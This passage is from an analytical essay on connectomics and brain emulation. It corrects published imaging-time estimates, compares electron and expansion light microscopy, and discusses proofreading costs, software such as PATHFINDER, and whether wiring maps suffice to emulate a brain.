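The published 0.69 years results from a unit error, not from omitted downtime, although it is close to what non-stop running would give. The preprint, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), starts from the 37-day figure, or 1.19 months, and divides it by four microscopes to get 0.3 months per cubic millimetre. It then treats the result as 0.3 cubic millimetres per month. One microscope should take four times as long as four do, or about 4.8 months per cubic millimetre, which is 0.21 cubic millimetres per month.

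Even the corrected figure may be generous. Zheng and colleagues report that one or two of their four microscopes were generally under repair or being used for testing and development.

In 2009 Huffman expected instruments about 1,000 times faster than the one that took a decade to image a cubic millimetre. At 148 days, the beam-deflection microscope is about 25 times faster. The many-beamed machines he was counting on were built, but a 61-beam model costing about $4 million took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human brain, 11 times faster than the decade-long instrument.

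Wang and colleagues used a lattice light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin plane of tissue from the side and photographs the whole plane at once. Its lens has to be so close to the sample that it can't image deep into the tissue, so they invented a gel that falls apart under violet light. The microscope images the top of the block, a sheet of violet light dissolves most of the imaged layer, and the process repeats. Software uses a thin overlap between layers to join them.

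They imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells, in ten days at twofold expansion. Collins and colleagues use the speed from this experiment but assume 4.5-fold expansion. They calculate that this would give voxels of 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 nanometres, which is within their threshold.

The problem is the starting voxel size of 56 × 56 × 135 nanometres. Wang and colleagues give this as the size in the original tissue, after allowing for the twofold expansion. Collins and colleagues treat it as the size in the swollen gel and divide by 4.5, so they count the initial twofold expansion twice. The data rate supports Wang and colleagues' description. If the voxels were that size in the swollen gel, the scan would have needed about 600 trillion of them for each of the two colours. Wang and colleagues' microscope peaked at nearly 2 trillion voxels an hour and ran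 for about 142 hours, so it can't have recorded even 300 trillion.

In a direct test, Wang and colleagues expanded a piece of human brain 4.4-fold and got voxels of 22 × 22 × 59 nanometres, which miss the threshold. They could follow axons down to about 150 nanometres across, three times the width of the thinnest ones. Reaching the voxels that Collins and colleagues assume would take about ninefold expansion. That would mean eight times the volume to image, which would take six weeks for a mouse and 270 years for a human.

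Light microscopy is still faster, but by a factor of about 9 instead of 50. Collins and colleagues also consider two other light-sheet microscopes, which would need tissue expanded 24-fold. They estimate that imaging would take 0.16 and 0.27 years for a mouse brain and 388 and 654 years for a human brain. These estimates avoid the double counting, and both microscopes would still be several times faster than electron microscopy, although nobody had yet used either one on tissue expanded that much.

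The figures for light microscopy leave out a good deal of laboratory work that would have to come first. The olfactory bulb images showed only axons and their insulation, but a connectome needs a stain that outlines every cell. Berkeley Lab's *VIPS pass new imaging method offers unprecedented access* (2025) still lists dense, uniform labelling deep inside large samples as an open problem. Swelling the tissue also spreads the dye out, so the camera may need longer exposures. Collins and colleagues hope brighter stains will make up for this.

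The brain also has to be cut into pieces. Blades stretch and tear the soft gel, and Collins and colleagues write that no proper method yet exists for sectioning a brain before or after expansion. Wang and colleagues' violet light makes a blade unnecessary within a block, but 333 microscopes can work on one brain at once only if it is in at least 333 pieces. Without cutting, one microscope would need 4.7 years to image a mouse brain, even by the published calculation. Collins and colleagues suggest adapting the light-based method to make the cuts, which seems sensible, but the figures for a large laboratory are hypothetical until someone does it.

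### The dates and the new bottleneck

Collins and colleagues think a mouse connectome is feasible in the next decade or so with either electron or light microscopy. Electron microscopy would need fully automatic tracing and at least several hundred million dollars, while light microscopy would need reliable ways to prepare, cut and image expanded tissue. Their estimate is more cautious than Payne's from two months earlier, which was perhaps five years, and Huffman is credited on both.

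They expect electron microscopy to remain impractical for a human connectome for a very long time. Light microscopy might manage it in about 25 to 50 years, or roughly 2050 to 2075, but they call this estimate highly uncertain and recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone spends enormous sums. The range includes 2070, Huffman's earlier date for a molecular scan, but a connectome contains far less information than a molecular scan, so the new dates are not a forecast of emulation.

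The paper also revises Huffman's 2009 view that imaging was the rate-limiting step. Collins and colleagues describe image processing as "an even larger bottleneck than image acquisition", because no software can trace neurons accurately enough without human help. Their comparison of microscopes therefore addresses the smaller problem and assumes that others will solve the larger one in time.

They are optimistic, with some reason, that progress in imaging will attract the necessary work on software. They cite RoboEM, an automatic tracing program whose developers estimated that it costs one four-hundredth as much as human annotation, with a similar error rate. But for now, more images of the same kind would mostly add to the proofreading backlog.

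Barcodes are a better answer because they change what is in the images. But recording 18 tags along with the shapes of the cells produces 19 times as much data at the same voxel size, and repeated rounds of staining and photographing add time. If the barcodes allowed voxels 48 nanometres on a side instead of 18, the larger voxels would offset the extra data. Collins and colleagues found no good measurements of how much coarser the voxels could be, and they recommend making such studies a priority.

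## Connectomics to the end of 2026 compared with Huffman's estimates

### Imaging speed

In 2009 Huffman said that slicing a cubic millimetre of brain took about a week, and that figure has held up very well. Collins and colleagues describe a descendant of ATLUM called GridTape, which collects over 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area and 40 nanometres thick. That comes to a cubic millimetre every six days. Other machines have reliably cut slices with nine times the area, so slicing a cubic millimetre could take less than a day.

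Imaging speed has improved much less than Huffman hoped. He estimated that imaging a cubic millimetre took a decade and expected instruments about 1,000 times faster, which would reduce that to 3.65 days. Yin, Brittain and colleagues (*A petascale automated imaging pipeline for mapping neuronal circuits*, 2020) imaged a little over a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in just under six months with six microscopes. One microscope would have needed about three years. The table compares this with the 61-beam microscope that Shapson-Coe and colleagues used on a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and with the beam-deflection microscope of Zheng and colleagues, whose speed is a projection.

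| Microscope | Time per cubic millimetre | Gain over 2009 | Number needed to reach 3.65 days | Price of that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues' | about 3 years | 3 times | 300 | $75 million |
| 61-beam | 326 days | 11 times | 90 | $360 million |
| Beam-deflection | 148 days | 25 times | 41 | $20 million |

A laboratory can get Huffman's 1,000-fold gain today, but only by buying a roomful of microscopes. The many-beamed design he was counting on is the most expensive way to reach it. The 61-beam microscope is a little over three times as fast as one of Yin and colleagues' microscopes but costs 16 times as much.

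Quoted speeds also overstate actual throughput. Yin and colleagues' six microscopes together recorded 3 billion pixels a second in bursts, or 600 million after allowing for stage movements and quality checks. At the lower rate and one byte per pixel, their 2 petabytes of images would take about 39 days. The project took more than four times as long, partly because it began with slower cameras.

Light microscopes have reached similar speeds on much smaller samples. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, expanded about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and imaged it in 6.5 hours, with voxels fine enough to trace the neurons. At that rate, imaging a whole cubic millimetre would take about 285 days, slightly less than the 61-beam microscope needed. This estimate extrapolates from a tiny sample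 and leaves out the work of preparing and joining a thousand such pieces.

### What researchers have mapped

The largest complete brain maps are still of fruit flies. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the map of a female brain published in 2024, which has about 140,000 neurons. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons, followed in *Nature* in June 2026. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents the equivalent map of a male. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026).

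Experts have proofread all three maps, but the maps are "complete" only in a slightly loose sense, because segmentation leaves orphans, which are fragments that the software hasn't attached to any neuron. Huang and colleagues ran their Autoproof program on a million unexamined orphans from the male fly. It found about 200,000 merges reliable enough to accept without a human check. These raised the completeness of the connections by only 1.3 percentage points, so most of the remaining fragments probably matter little individually.

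The next brain mapped will probably be a larval zebrafish's. Researchers recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one fish, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. They had expected to finish the connectome in 2026, but in September Januszewski and Jain still called the fully proofread map "upcoming".

Researchers have imaged and segmented the cubic millimetres of mouse and human cortex but have proofread only part of each. A cubic millimetre of mouse brain holds about 140,000 neurons on average, as many as the whole fly brain, and their branches are much longer. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Many of the axons also extend beyond the imaged block, so even perfect proofreading wouldn't show where they go.

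Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health started a programme to scan about a thirtieth of one (roughly 17 cubic millimetres) by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a full wiring diagram by 2033. Google is also working on part of a mouse brain. Researchers quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect a full map to take another 10 to 15 years, two or three times as long as Payne's prediction for E11.

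Some people in the field have priorities other than mapping a bigger brain next. Bock is now building a service for smaller projects that compare samples, intended for biologists who lack access to microscopes like his, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). The service resembles 3Scan's business in that customers want good images of modest pieces of tissue, but Bock's microscopes, unlike 3Scan's, can show synapses.

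### Proofreading as the main cost

Payne wrote in 2024 that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost of a connectome. Adapting figures from a Wellcome Trust report, he estimated that an electron-microscope map of a mouse brain would cost $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

Those figures put proofreading at 86% to 95% of the total, so Payne's "more than 95%" is a slight exaggeration even at the top of the range. His annual figures don't quite fit either, since $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years is $14 billion to $30 billion. Neither problem changes the conclusion much. Imaging is 1% to 4% of the cost, so even free microscopes would barely reduce the total.

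The imaging estimate is also somewhat optimistic. Schons describes the Wellcome plan as 20 electron microscopes running continuously for five years, which gives each microscope 73 days to image a cubic millimetre. That is twice as fast as even the beam-deflection projection, though the plan's larger voxels account for some of the difference.

Balwit gives a similar share for the fly, with about 95% of a cost of over $40 million going to proofreading. This seems implausible, because FlyWire needed 33 person-years of proofreading, each of which would have cost over a million dollars. The $40 million presumably includes other labour, such as identifying cell types and developing software. The 95% figure is therefore better evidence that most of the budget went to human work than that most of it went to correcting segmentation errors.

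#### PATHFINDER

Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, addresses the problem with better software. It first cuts the images into deliberately small fragments, so that few of them contain parts of two neurons. It then proposes ways to join the fragments, and a neural network trained on proofread neurons scores how plausible each resulting shape is. For example, an axon with a second trunk is probably two axons that the software joined by mistake. In a test on the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as earlier software.

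Schons gives its proofreading speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. For a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres,

500,000,000,000 / 67,200 = 7.4 million hours

At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 3,700 working years, or more than 100 times the labour FlyWire needed. A staff of 500 would take about seven and a half years.

Schons's hours are almost certainly hours of human work, although the wording could mean that the software does the proofreading at this speed. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reducing PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, which implies a total of about 3,570. The two totals agree, but they are not independent, because PATHFINDER's developers were involved in both.

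By Schons's account, PATHFINDER reduces proofreading about 80-fold. Applying that to the estimates Payne used gives a very different budget:

| | Earlier estimate | With 80 times less proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | $300 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $800 million |
| Proofreading | $7 billion to $21 billion | $88 million to $263 million |
| Imaging's share of the total | 1% to 4% | 22% to 25% |

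This makes Huffman's emphasis on imaging look better than it did in 2024. Once proofreading is cheap, computing becomes the largest expense, and a faster microscope saves a meaningful part of the budget. Payne expects more efficient segmentation software to cut computing costs by a factor of 10 to 100, which would leave imaging as one of the two main expenses.

But the 80-fold figure is close to a best case, because it comes from a small, well-prepared sample. A whole brain will have patches of bad staining, damaged slices and axons that run for centimetres. The software has many more chances to make mistakes on a long axon, and one bad merge near the cell body can misplace thousands of synapses.

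#### Training on artificial neurons

The newest improvement to PATHFINDER addresses a shortage of training examples. Its shape-scoring network learned from only 1,795 proofread axons, and proofreading more is the expensive work the software is meant to replace. Rieger and colleagues therefore trained a second model, MoGen, to generate synthetic neuron fragments. MoGen starts with 8,192 random points in space and moves them step by step until they form a realistic surface.

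They generated 126 million artificial examples of wrongly merged axons and used them for a tenth of the bad examples in the network's training. The reconstruction then had 4.4% fewer errors. Halving the errors would take about 16 more gains of that size, but this one needed no extra proofreading, so other groups can probably use the same method.

#### PRISM

E11's method, PRISM, trains segmentation models on protein barcodes and cell outlines together. If two fragments appear to join but have different barcodes, the software can reject the merge. Payne reported a significant improvement over segmentation from grey images but wrote that much work remained before proofreading would stop being the bottleneck.

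E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* says the demonstration covers 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, which is a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or one 50,000th of a mouse brain. E11 reconstructed a sparse set of the neurons in it, which is easier than reconstructing all of them because there are fewer neighbours to confuse. The result is good evidence that barcodes can guide tracing, but a connectome needs the same accuracy with nearly every cell labelled.

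Payne planned to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year. At that pace, going from the hippocampus sample to a whole mouse brain would take 4.7 years. This fits his five-year forecast, but only if E11 meets the tenfold target every year.

### Whether a wiring map is enough

The fly connectome let researchers test for the first time whether a wiring map can predict what a whole brain does. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in the female fly's brain. They sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread along the mapped connections. The model calculated each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strength of each connection and whether that connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

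Schons reports that the model's firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced the brain activity behind an act of feeding and an act of grooming. This is a success for the structural approach, because the group got a useful prediction about feeding without having to record every neuron in a fly.

But the model is far from an emulated fly. Most of the virtual brain was silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the model did not fly, court or learn. The modellers also had to supply values that electron microscope images don't directly give, such as the strength of each synapse and how quickly a neuron recovers after firing. Zanichelli and colleagues add that current models mostly leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as hormones change how whole circuits behave. This is a serious omission even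 for feeding, because a fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry.

Researchers can also get the missing numbers by training the model. Balwit describes a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, built by researchers at the Janelia Research Campus and the University of Tübingen. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, explains that such studies combine machine learning with existing knowledge of a circuit to infer what individual neurons do. For instance, if researchers know that a circuit detects motion, they can adjust the unknown parameters until the model detects motion too, then compare its neurons with real ones.

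Fiete thinks these results are promising and that uploading may be possible. She also points out that the method would be hard to extend to a whole brain, because nobody knows what most of the circuits do. Personal memories are especially hard, because a modeller can't train a circuit to recall a particular childhood holiday without already knowing what the person remembered.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. However, the researchers had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, so the model did not reproduce any particular person's connections. They also gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

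#### The argument from the worm

The best evidence against relying on wiring is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published the connectome of its 302 neurons in 1986, but forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who hopes to build digital brains, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. If a complete map isn't enough to emulate 302 neurons, then a faster way of mapping the human brain's 86 billion seems to address the wrong problem.

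Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, replies that the worm is harder to emulate than it looks. Modellers need recordings of living neurons to set their models' parameters, and a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that can move freely. On this view, worm emulation has failed because researchers lack data about the worm's neural activity, and a larger but more convenient animal, such as a zebrafish, could be emulated first.

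This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the worm proves emulation impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that models based on the worm's connectome, with simulated bodies, now reproduce some of its behaviours. But this reply means conceding Deng's main point, since it attributes the failure to the lack of something the wiring diagram doesn't provide. Deng proposes a similar remedy, adding the chemical identity of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

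Neither side's argument rules out emulation from a richer scan. A connectome records only a small part of what preserved tissue contains, so the failure to emulate the worm from its connectome is weak evidence of what researchers could infer from a map that also included receptors and ion channels. Huffman's mitochondria proposal was an early attempt to infer function from a structural scan.

The need for recordings from living brains is a much bigger problem for Huffman's purposes than for neuroscience in general. Although a laboratory can record from a zebrafish before scanning it, nobody can record from a brain that Alcor has already preserved. Even for living mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of individual neurons to cover only part of the brain for the foreseeable future. They add that passive recordings often leave several sets of parameters equally plausible, so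 researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and observe the effects.

That leaves inferring function from structure and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. They plan to start with worms, fish and flies, and to collect wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individuals. Researchers could then learn rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and test them on an animal whose recordings they had held back. The zebrafish data make such a test possible for nearly a whole vertebrate brain. If the rules failed there, better scans of human brains would be of little use for emulation until someone found out what was missing.

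Schons calls this kind of inference speculative, but considers it very promising and surprisingly little studied. If researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, though it could come 20 to 50 years later. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals to fill the gaps. Such an emulation might think and behave like a human without having any particular person's memories, which Huffman wanted future historians to recover.
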